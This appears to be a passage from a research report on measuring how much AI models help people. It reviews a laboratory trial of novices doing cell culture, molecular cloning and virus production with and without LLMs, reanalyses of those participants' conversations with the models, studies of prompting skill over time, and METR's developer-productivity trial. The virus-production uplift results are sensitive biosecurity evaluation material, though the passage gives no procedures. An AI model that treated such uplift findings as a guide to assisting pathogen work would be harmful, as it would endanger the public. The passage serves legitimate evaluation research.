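When a trial with real people finds no significant uplift, the cause could be the model, the users, the task or too few participants. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a useful case because they published detailed results for each task, and another team later studied the participants' conversations with the models.

In the laboratory, the group with LLMs completed the core sequence no more often than the group with the internet alone, which surprised many experts. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices in the computer-based biology study described earlier also gained a lot from models of the same period.

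### Results on the separate tasks

The core sequence was cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Participants also did a micropipetting warm-up and an extra RNA quantification task. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 favours the AI group.

| Task | AI group | Control group | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
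| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the evidence is strongest for cell culture (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded at cell culture (P = 0.025). These P-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, so two-sided tests would roughly double them. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks.

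The AI group led in virus production partly because more people in that group had succeeded at cell culture, which was required before attempting virus production. Among those who had succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 in the AI group (26%) and 9 of 42 in the control group (21%) succeeded at virus production.

The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task depend on each other. Someone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so a small early lead can be counted several times.

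Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model assumes that AI access has similar effects on different tasks, and it allows for differences in participants' ability. For a "typical" task, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI access helps. The ratio of about 1.4 in the paper's abstract is therefore an estimate for a hypothetical further task. For the core sequence, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

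That estimate is above 1, even though the AI group completed the sequence slightly less often, because the model also uses data from tasks at which more people succeeded. This is a reasonable way to handle sparse data, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had completed the sequence. The estimate makes a modest benefit plausible but doesn't establish one.

### Too few successes

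Before the trial, the researchers used pilot work to estimate that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A separate survey of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the sequence. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change such a result. With two more completions, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

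Given the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 means a rise to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled the completion rate. A rough calculation suggests that an 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 630 participants, around four times as many as the trial had.

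The trial was more informative about absolute differences than about ratios. The forecasters' figures imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which the trial can't rule out because its interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. But they also imply an uplift of 15 percentage points, which is well above the interval for the difference, −9.9 to 6.9 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against the absolute uplift the forecasters expected, at least for novices like these with eight weeks to work. It is much weaker evidence against a doubling, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds 6.6 points, which is within the interval.

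The result to explain is therefore why uplift wasn't larger, rather than why it was zero. Several ordinary explanations don't fit. The AI group did use the models, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. Only four people in the control group reported using AI, all of them occasionally, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The same number of people in each group, 64, met the attendance requirement. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to have been a major cause.

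### Testing the weak elicitation explanation

Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may have struggled to elicit the models' full capabilities, and that the study may understate what more proficient novices could do. The METR post adds that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well.

The most quoted evidence for this is that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But the training before assignment had covered image tools, so these people had at least been told about them. The 40% figure may also be too high, because the researchers could count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the tokens. It is also unclear whether more images would have helped, which the METR post treats as a question for further data.

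The researchers tested whether heavier users of the models did better on only one task, cell culture. Neither the number of tokens nor the number of images predicted success on it. The odds ratio for images was 0.95, with an interval of 0.59 to 1.52. If participants had failed simply because they didn't use the models enough, heavier users should have done better.

This counts against the simplest version of the explanation but is weak evidence about skill. People may upload more pictures because their cells are dying, and the earlier problems with treating heavy use as skill apply here too. Cell culture was also a poor choice for testing elicitation, though it was the only practical one because so few people succeeded at the later tasks. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get accurate answers about molecular cloning, so prompting skill might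 have made little difference in cell culture but a lot in cloning.

The results on previous LLM experience don't fit well with the weak elicitation explanation. People who reported more experience had somewhat better odds of succeeding at cell culture in the control group (an odds ratio of 1.35), but somewhat worse odds in the AI group (0.78). The effect of AI access therefore seemed to shrink as experience increased, with each standard deviation of experience multiplying it by 0.57 (interval 0.28 to 1.16). If weak elicitation had been the main problem, this factor should have been above 1.

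In a trial this small, the pattern could easily be chance (P = 0.12). It also rests on self-reports, and all participants had just taken the same four-hour course, which may have reduced the differences between them. These figures don't support the idea that experienced users gain more from AI, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that they gain less.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people in the AI group became less convinced that LLMs were helping them, while people in the control group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the models' limitations, since both groups reported similar effort and frustration. But users who never learned how to get better answers might have become disillusioned in the same way.

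The participants' lack of domain skill may have mattered as much as their lack of skill at prompting. Biology benchmarks for AI models mostly use questions that experts wrote in technical language. Half of the participants were studying biological subjects, but they had very little laboratory experience, and a short course in prompting wouldn't make up for that. Researchers who want to know how much AI helps novices shouldn't correct for this inexperience, because not knowing the subject is part of being a novice.

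### Wrong advice and the reanalysis of the transcripts

At first, a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle in molecular cloning. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for the task, and the researchers recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so it seemed that 44 had started with the right materials and failed at the lab work.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published a different account in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reconstructed what participants had done and examined the participants' conversations with the models. They first looked at a step in molecular cloning done entirely on a computer, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting bench work. They expected a model with enough context to give correct advice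 on this step, and they could usually verify each participant's choice from a laboratory notebook.

Many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reclassified people by what they had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong materials, and another four had used the right materials with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% based on the original records.

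Hands-on difficulties still mattered, since 17 people made workable choices and failed anyway. But 31 of the 60 made a mistake that had nothing to do with manual skill. If all 31 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, about 25 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32%, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who made the right choices may also have been more capable at the bench, so it is a rough upper limit on what better choices at this step could have added for people who got as far as requesting materials.

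The wrong choices could have come from the models or from the people using them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They say mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and conclude that future studies could find greater uplift. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often gave wrong answers on this task. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

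According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the mid-2025 models also handled low-quality prompts much less well, so poor prompting may have been partly responsible for some of the wrong answers. If a model answers correctly when given all the relevant details but incorrectly when asked vaguely, a more skilled user would have got better advice from it. A newer model that handles vague questions well would give less skilled users much of the same benefit. The trial's average result can't show how many of the 31 mistakes better prompts would have prevented.

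The reclassified figures are for the AI group, so they help explain why so many of its members failed at cloning. They don't directly explain why the AI group did no better than the control group, which had to make the same choices using only web pages. If AI access added nothing at this step, the models' advice must have been about as unreliable in practice as what people could find for themselves.

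Even 2026 models do not always give good advice on laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had failed to apply. This is a company's own benchmark, with one attempt per task, and its research decisions differ from the trial's tasks. But it suggests that users can still get considerably more from a current model if they know what to point out, which usually takes domain skill.

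### How much hands-on knowledge explains

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A lack of it may have held participants back. Their preference for YouTube fits this explanation, as does the failure of 17 people at the bench after they had made workable choices.

The differences between tasks fit the tacit-knowledge explanation less well. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye. But more than half of the control group managed it without AI, and it was the task with the strongest evidence that AI helped. The AI group did worse than the control group only at molecular cloning, which included a purely computational step. If tacit knowledge had been the main limit on uplift, the results should have been closer to the reverse.

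This comparison isn't decisive. Cell culture had by far the most successes of the core tasks, so a benefit was easier to detect there, and the cloning result is compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Still, the evidence of wrong advice is more direct than the evidence of a lack of manual skill that advice couldn't make up for. The trial doesn't rule out a substantial effect of elicitation skill, mainly in molecular cloning, but it didn't measure that effect separately.

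### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory got the opposite result, which can be just as hard to interpret. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1. On their first attempt at a three-day task, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed the result for three people with ChatGPT and two without.

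All of these differences favour AI, but even the largest would arise by chance about one time in four if AI had no effect. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which could include helping them write a prompt. The AI group's results therefore partly reflect the staff's skill at prompting.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed, which a table of successes and failures would not have shown. In preliminary sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers also found this interface distracting, and users of o1 said that its long answers slowed them down.

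Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into parts that every participant attempts, even after failing an earlier part. This helps to locate the failures, and it would have made the virus production results in the larger trial easier to interpret. They go too far, however, when they argue that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. Detailed observation can show how people go wrong with AI, but a control group is still needed to show whether they would have done better without it.

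### An order of checks for a null result

The following order starts with checks that need only the published results and leaves new experiments until last.

1. Compare the interval with the smallest uplift that would matter for the decision, both as a ratio and in percentage points. If the interval includes it, the study hasn't ruled it out. If the interval excludes it, the study has answered the practical question for the people it tested, whatever the cause.

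2. Check that the groups really differed in their use of AI. Look at how many people in the AI group hardly used it, how many in the control group used it anyway, and whether more people dropped out of one group than the other.

3. Check whether the outcome could have shown an effect. When almost everyone fails or almost everyone succeeds, there is little room for a difference to appear. Intermediate steps can help, preferably ones that the researchers specified in advance.

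4. Have a specialist put the task to the same version of the model, with good prompts and all the relevant files. Then run participants' opening prompts on it and have someone who doesn't know which participants succeeded grade the answers. The combination of results narrows down the cause:

| Answers to the specialist | Answers to participants | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | The model's capability |
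| Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Elicitation, or the domain skill needed to ask well |
| Mostly right | Mostly right | What happened later in the conversation or after it |

5. Find out what participants did with the advice they received. Notebooks and submitted work can separate people who rejected or misunderstood a correct answer from people who followed it and failed in practice. As the cloning results show, a record that someone requested the right materials isn't enough if they went on to use different ones.

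6. Look at whether people with more elicitation skill gained more, using a measure taken before random assignment. This comes late because few trials are large enough for a clear answer.

7. Test the remaining explanation with a new experiment. If elicitation is the likely problem, randomly assign some AI users to better training on that kind of task. If practical skill is the likely problem, give some participants correct written instructions from a specialist. Should they do no better than the control group, better answers from a chatbot probably wouldn't have helped much either.

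## Why average skill changes over time

A team that repeated the laboratory trial today would be testing both newer models and people who have had another year to get used to AI. In the weighted sum given earlier, average uplift depends on the share of users at each skill level and how much each group gains. The shares change as people practise, learn from each other, and start or stop using AI, and the gains change with new models and products. Not all of these changes raise the average, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

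### Learning through use

People usually get better at things they do often, so skill at prompting should rise with use. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared one week of February conversations from Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with conversations from newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

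Part of this gap came from differences in what people used Claude for. Among users doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, the gap fell to about 3 points. It rose to about 4 when the analysis also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal purposes. So easier tasks alone don't explain the gap between experienced users and others.

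This doesn't show that practice caused the difference. Anthropic compared different people in the same week instead of following the same people over time, and early adopters may have been more technical from the start. People who get poor results are probably also more likely to give up, and the data don't include anyone who has left.

Suppose 120 people sign up. Sixty of them succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other sixty in 50%, so the average is 60%. Over six months, 40 of the less successful people leave. The average for the remaining 80 is:

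(60 × 70% + 20 × 50%) / 80 = 65%

If the newest users resemble the original 120, those who joined earlier will look 5 points better, even though nobody has learned anything. Adjusting for the task wouldn't remove this gap if the people who stayed were better at every task. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it may recognise success more easily when the user has stated a clear goal.

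*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024 and found that individuals improved only slightly. The complexity of a person's messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6 to 10%, and their task completion rate rose by 0 to 2%. The differences between the most and least active users were about ten times as large as these changes and were already present in early conversations. People also tried a narrower range of uses over time.

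But the measure of task completion was weak. Two people who checked a sample of conversations agreed with each other on only 62% of them. Conversations labelled incomplete often had no concrete task, such as when the user typed only "Hi". Long sentences aren't a sign of skill either. Some users may therefore have learned things that Hicke and Tomlinson couldn't detect. Six months in 2024 also may not be typical of later years.

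Habits of phrasing also seem to form early. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed 139,535 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024, separating what each person asked for from how they phrased it. Regular users settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five sessions, though they kept bringing new kinds of task. People who said "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

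These users don't look like people who keep experimenting until they find what works best, although saying "please" is not a skill, and a person with only two ways of phrasing requests may get excellent results from both. These users may also be keener than the average user, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that the dataset behind this study over-represents heavy users.

These studies suggest that ordinary use raises skill slowly after the first few sessions. They are weaker evidence about people who are determined to learn. In Expert L's example, a complete novice might succeed after six months of learning. That novice would presumably be practising towards a goal and checking the results, which most people chatting with Copilot were not doing.

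### Techniques that spread

People can also become more skilled without much practice, by copying a colleague, taking a course or using someone else's prompt. Jahani and colleagues mention the growing number of prompt libraries and tutorials. The spread of techniques should raise average skill if the techniques work, but people also pass on ones that don't, as they seem to have done with the Midjourney prompt mentioned earlier.

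There is little direct evidence on how quickly good techniques spread. The training experiments described earlier show that a short course can change how people prompt, but not whether they then teach others. If a few good techniques had become common, people's phrasing should have grown more alike. Zhu and colleagues measured the distance between requests, where 0 means identical wording. A user's own requests grew closer together with experience, from about 0.11 to 0.08, but the distance between different users' requests stayed at around 0.156.

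That result is evidence against a rapid spread of prompting techniques in 2023 and early 2024, at least of those that show up in the opening message. It can't show the effect of more recent courses, or of advice such as "upload the spreadsheet" or "check the sources". Techniques probably spread faster within workplaces than between them, so staff at two firms studied in the same month could have very different levels of skill.

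### New users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Growth that large can lower users' average skill even if every user is improving. Suppose that 40% of the first 100 million users were high-skill in 2023 and 60% are now. Suppose also that none of the other 1.1 billion had used a chatbot in 2023, and that 15% of them are high-skill now. The share of all users who are high-skill would then have fallen from 40% to about 19%.

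| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill people among the first 100 million | 40 million | 60 million |
| High-skill people among the other 1.1 billion | 0 | 165 million |
| High-skill share of current users | 40% | 19% |
| High-skill share of all 1.2 billion people | 3% | 19% |

The high-skill share of current users has halved, although nobody has become less skilled. If low-skill users still gain 5 points and high-skill users 20, a trial that recruited current users would have found an uplift of 11 points in 2023 and would find about 8 now. A trial that recruited from all 1.2 billion people, including non-users, would have found about 5.5 points in 2023 and would also find about 8 now. Average skill therefore fell among people who use AI but rose in the whole population. A recruitment rule such as "uses a chatbot every week" admits a different set of people each year.

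New users have changed the mix of conversations in both directions. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's consumer site, and the schooling needed to understand users' messages fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Anthropic attributes the shift towards personal use partly to an influx of more casual users. On Bing Copilot in 2024, the mix moved the other way. Over six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson attributed these shifts mainly to people who joined later, since existing users changed much less.

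Neither set of figures measures elicitation skill, because a simple request can be well made. But they show that a trend in the average can come almost entirely from changes in who uses the product. If prompts get longer or more ambitious over a year, a research team can't conclude that people are learning unless it has followed the same people.

### What models and products do for the user

AI systems now do some of the work that used to depend on the user's prompting. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, so people no longer have to tell them to. A chatbot that asks when a headache began can get a detail the patient left out. Memory lets a product reuse facts from earlier conversations, and an agent can search files that a user once had to find and upload.

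These features raise the gain for people at a given skill level, probably most for those who would otherwise have left something out. In a trial, this looks the same as users becoming more skilled, even though their skill hasn't changed. Participants given a fresh account also lose whatever their own account's memory has stored about them and their work, so their results may understate what they would normally get.

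The June edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) suggests how much the product can change what the user does. When people produced a blog post or article in Claude's chat product or in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, an agent designed mainly for programming, the median session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

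A more capable model explains only part of the difference. Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model in that comparison, far more often than the other products did (54% against 10%). But even among conversations with the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude left fewer decisions to the user in Claude Code, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. The product therefore seems to matter too, although people choose their products, and someone who writes blog posts in a programming tool is unlikely to be a typical user. The single prompt may also have relied on much earlier preparation, and the figures don't measure the quality of the posts.

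### Old techniques and new skills

As models improve, some of what people learned about prompting stops being useful. Researchers at the Wharton School have tested popular prompting advice in a series of reports. In the first, *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 very hard science questions, repeating each question 100 times with each version of the prompt. One version began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question".

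For GPT-4o, politeness raised the success rate on one question by 61 percentage points and lowered it on another by 63, but across all the questions these effects largely cancelled out. A person who tried both versions of the prompt on just one question could easily have concluded that politeness works, or that it backfires, and some prompting folklore may start this way.

An instruction about the answer's format had a clearer effect, mainly on consistency. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 points. The share it answered correctly in most attempts hardly changed (1.5 points, p = 0.59). So the instruction's value depends on whether the user needs an answer that is usually right or always right. Both models date from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model.

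The third Wharton report, from August 2025, found that offering a model a tip or threatening it had no significant effect on benchmark scores. The fourth found that assigning a model an expert persona, such as a tax expert, made no useful difference to factual accuracy on most of the models tested. Yet Penn Today reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged users to assign roles. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says that people first assumed personas would help a lot, "but it matters less today". A role could still help set the tone of a letter, which the factual questions didn't test.

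It is harder to say whether 2026 models are less sensitive to wording in general. Rodriguez and colleagues comment that these models handle low-quality prompts much better than mid-2025 models did, which suggests they are, but the comment is based on one laboratory task. The Wharton results don't establish a trend either, because the first report found that politeness had little overall effect on models that were already old, so some of these tricks may never have worked.

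Prompting advice changes more slowly than models do. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers ordinary users prompt templates that still recommend personas for general conversation and step-by-step prompting for reasoning. One example improves a question about visiting Paris by adding "Assume you are a travel guide and I love off-seasons". The user's preference for off-seasons probably accounts for most of the improvement, because the model couldn't have had that information otherwise. Supplying such information is likely to stay useful for longer than assigning a persona.

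Most outdated habits only waste a little time, but some can do harm. A user who learned to break every job into small pieces may prevent an agent from working out how the pieces fit together. Jahani and colleagues note that prompts that work on one version of a model may work less well or fail entirely on the next. Zhu and colleagues report that after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, some users complained that their usual prompting strategies no longer worked as well.

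People may reconsider their prompting habits when they try a new model. Zhu and colleagues identified 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 regularly and then tried GPT-4. Their first requests to GPT-4 differed from their last ones to GPT-3.5 by about as much as a beginner's early attempts differ from each other. These people chose to switch, so they may have been more adventurous than most. The analysis also doesn't show whether their new phrasing worked better.

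These changes make elicitation skill harder to measure. A test that gives people credit for assigning a role or asking for step-by-step reasoning would have made some sense in 2023, but would now partly measure how long ago they learned to prompt. Experienced users could score well on it without gaining anything extra from AI. Before using an older test, a research team should check that its scores still predict how well people do with a current model.

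Other skills have become more valuable. Someone who delegates to an agent has to describe the finished product, decide what the agent may do alone and check work they didn't watch. Over half of the participants in the data-science study by Ma and colleagues missed a serious mistake by their agent. Users also have to choose a model, and they seem to do this sensibly on the whole. According to Anthropic, paying Claude users chose Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones.

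### Losing the skill to work alone

People need to know something about a subject to judge an AI's answers, and they could lose that knowledge by relying on AI. The best evidence so far comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants solved a series of problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

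| Experiment | Solved unaided after using AI | Solved by control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% |
| 2: fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet this threshold by copying GPT-5's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left a stronger control group. In the second experiment, the researchers used a test taken before anyone had access to AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points (p = 0.019). People who had used AI also skipped more problems in all three experiments, though the difference in the second could have been due to chance.

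In the second experiment, how people used the AI seemed to matter. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, which suggests that differences between the people who made each choice explain at least part of the pattern.

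The control group may have done better because they had just practised on a dozen increasingly hard problems, while many people in the AI group had asked for answers. The experiments therefore don't show that people forgot how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. People in the AI group may also have tried less hard because they were annoyed at losing the tool, since wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or builds up over months of use. They also didn't test whether participants became worse at spotting an AI's mistakes, which is the change that would affect elicitation.

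If longer use does erode unaided skill, people will become worse at judging AI's answers and get less from it, which lowers measured uplift. But the control group will also do worse, which raises measured uplift. In the invented example, the control group scores 50 and the AI group 58. If years of reliance reduced the control group's score to 46 while the AI group still scored 58, uplift would rise from 8 points to 12 without anyone doing better. Researchers should therefore report both groups' scores, not only the difference.

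A short-lived effect would matter in trials where each person alternates between working with and without AI, as ten of the participants did in the computer-based biology study. If using AI on one question makes people try less hard on the next, their unaided scores fall and the measured uplift is too large.

### Will better models make elicitation skill irrelevant?

Some people expect elicitation to be a temporary problem. They argue that models keep getting better at working out what users mean, so careful and careless prompters will soon get the same results, and studies of AI assistance can ignore the difference between them. The declining value of personas supports this view, as do the blog posts that took one prompt instead of 13 rounds.

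The argument is fairly convincing for short tasks in which the instructions contain everything the model needs. But getting useful work from a model has always depended on more than wording. A model can't take account of symptoms a patient hasn't mentioned unless it asks about them and the patient answers accurately. It also can't determine which of two reasonable goals a user has in mind, as the automatic rewriting of DALL-E 3 prompts showed. And a correct answer doesn't help someone who rejects or overlooks it, as many people did in the medical trial.

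A better model can make skill more valuable. In the picture-copying experiment by Jahani and colleagues, better prompts helped mainly on the newer model. People also tend to attempt harder work when a tool allows it, as the highly fluent users did in the conversations Potts and Sudhof studied, and they can then fail in new ways.

The most recent evidence is mixed. Longer-standing Claude users still had a 3- to 4-point advantage in February 2026, just as Claude Opus 4.6 came out. But the gap was modest, may not have come from skill, and doesn't show whether experience helps with the stronger models released since. The hints in the LabBench test suggest that a skilled user could still get better results even from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, though the skill needed there is mostly knowledge of laboratory work.

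The claim seems right about tricks of wording but not about elicitation as a whole. A direct test would randomly assign skilled and unskilled users to an older or a newer model and compare the gap between the two groups on each model. If the claim is correct, the gap should be close to zero with the newer model, on tasks hard enough that it sometimes fails.

### A rising average and a narrowing spread

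Average skill and the differences between users can change independently, so a rising average doesn't necessarily mean that users are becoming more alike. Suppose a developer replaces the model in the invented example with one of two new models. The first asks users for missing details, and the second is much better at following long, exact instructions. In both cases, 20% of the general public is still high-skill.

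| | Low-skill gain | High-skill gain | Average uplift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 | 20 | 8 | 15 |
| Model that asks for details | 12 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Model that follows long instructions | 8 | 38 | 14 | 30 |

Both new models raise average uplift to 14 points, but one narrows the gap between users and the other doubles it. A study that reported only the average would not show this difference, which would matter to a developer worried about a few very capable users.

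The average can also rise through learning while the spread stays the same. In the earlier example, the high-skill share rises from 20% to 80% and average uplift rises from 8 points to 17. The standard deviation of people's gains is 6 points both before and after, because gains vary as much when 80% of people are highly skilled as when 20% are.

There is reasonably good evidence that typical people are getting more from AI, mainly because models and products do more of the work and far more people have now used a chatbot. The evidence that users are becoming more alike is weak. In 2024, Copilot users differed from one another far more than they changed over time, and people's phrasing did not converge. Anthropic suggests that early adopters' advantage could deepen inequality at work. Riedl and Weidmann found that AI gave the most help to people who were less able to solve the problems alone,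 but this would narrow differences in domain skill, not elicitation skill.

Researchers can also wrongly conclude that differences in prompting skill have narrowed. If they give people the same test in 2024 and 2026, and the newer model solves nearly every problem when users just paste in the instructions, almost everyone will score near the top and the spread of scores will shrink. The same people might still differ as much as ever on a task that is difficult for the newer model.

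## Repeating a study: software developers in 2025 and 2026

When users and models have both changed since a study, the obvious response is to repeat it. METR repeated its trial of experienced software developers, and within a year the estimate moved from a slowdown to an apparent speedup. It is still unclear how much of that change came from developers getting better at using AI.

### The first round

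*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, so every developer worked under both conditions. This removes most of the noise from differences between developers, which makes such a small group usable.

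Developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative figure means that AI saved time. The result was +19%, so tasks took about a fifth longer with AI. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers adjusted for this using the forecasts made before assignment.)

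The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. This second estimate was wrong by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work, which is a strong reason not to use people's own estimates of uplift in place of a trial.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large, complicated code. The AI's output was unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions), and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that developers relied on. The evidence was unclear for ten other explanations, including weak elicitation.

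### The dispute over practice with Cursor

Of the developers, 93% had used LLMs before, but only 44% had used Cursor. The researchers gave each developer a half-hour introductory call, which included basic training in Cursor, and sent occasional tips later. The programmer Simon Willison argued that the study had mainly measured a steep learning curve, with developers slowing down while they worked out how to fit AI into their routine. *On METR's AI Coding RCT* credits Emmett Shear with a similar argument and agrees that experience with chatbots doesn't transfer cleanly to AI coding tools. But it points out that people on a steep learning curve should have improved quickly, and these developers apparently didn't.

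AI slowed down developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. Leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference, but that check is limited because seven of the 16 developers did no more than eight, which leaves only 29 tasks by nine people. At about two hours a task, the average developer spent only around 17 hours on AI tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about what someone could learn in several hundred hours.

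The paper originally identified one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, whose work beyond that point was about 25% faster with AI. Commentators emphasized this result. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reported a 38% increase in speed for this developer, though it warned that one person proves little. After publication, a second developer, who was slower with AI, corrected their self-reported experience and told the researchers they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. The estimate for people with over 50 hours, now based on these two developers, moves from a 25% speedup to roughly zero.

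Nate Rush, one of the study's authors, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools. This is evidence against inexperience as a complete explanation for the slowdown. But the earlier trials that timed developers used simpler, artificial tasks, and skill may matter more on large projects where AI often fails. Rush also noted that expert forecasters knew the developers had limited experience and still predicted large speedups. The slowdown therefore surprised the experts, but more practice might still have helped. He accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire and said the study didn't really address them.

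His most useful point was that much more practice with AI might also have made the developers worse at programming without it, which would have raised the measured speedup even if they had become no faster with AI.

A statistics adviser to METR argued in a comment on *On METR's AI Coding RCT* that a developer skilled enough to know when AI won't help should never be slowed down much, because they can just not use it. By that standard, the slowdown suggests that the developers misjudged when to use AI. But they may have had other reasons to use it. Some found the work less tiring with AI, several said that being in an experiment had led them to overuse it, and the researchers paid them by the hour.

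### The second round

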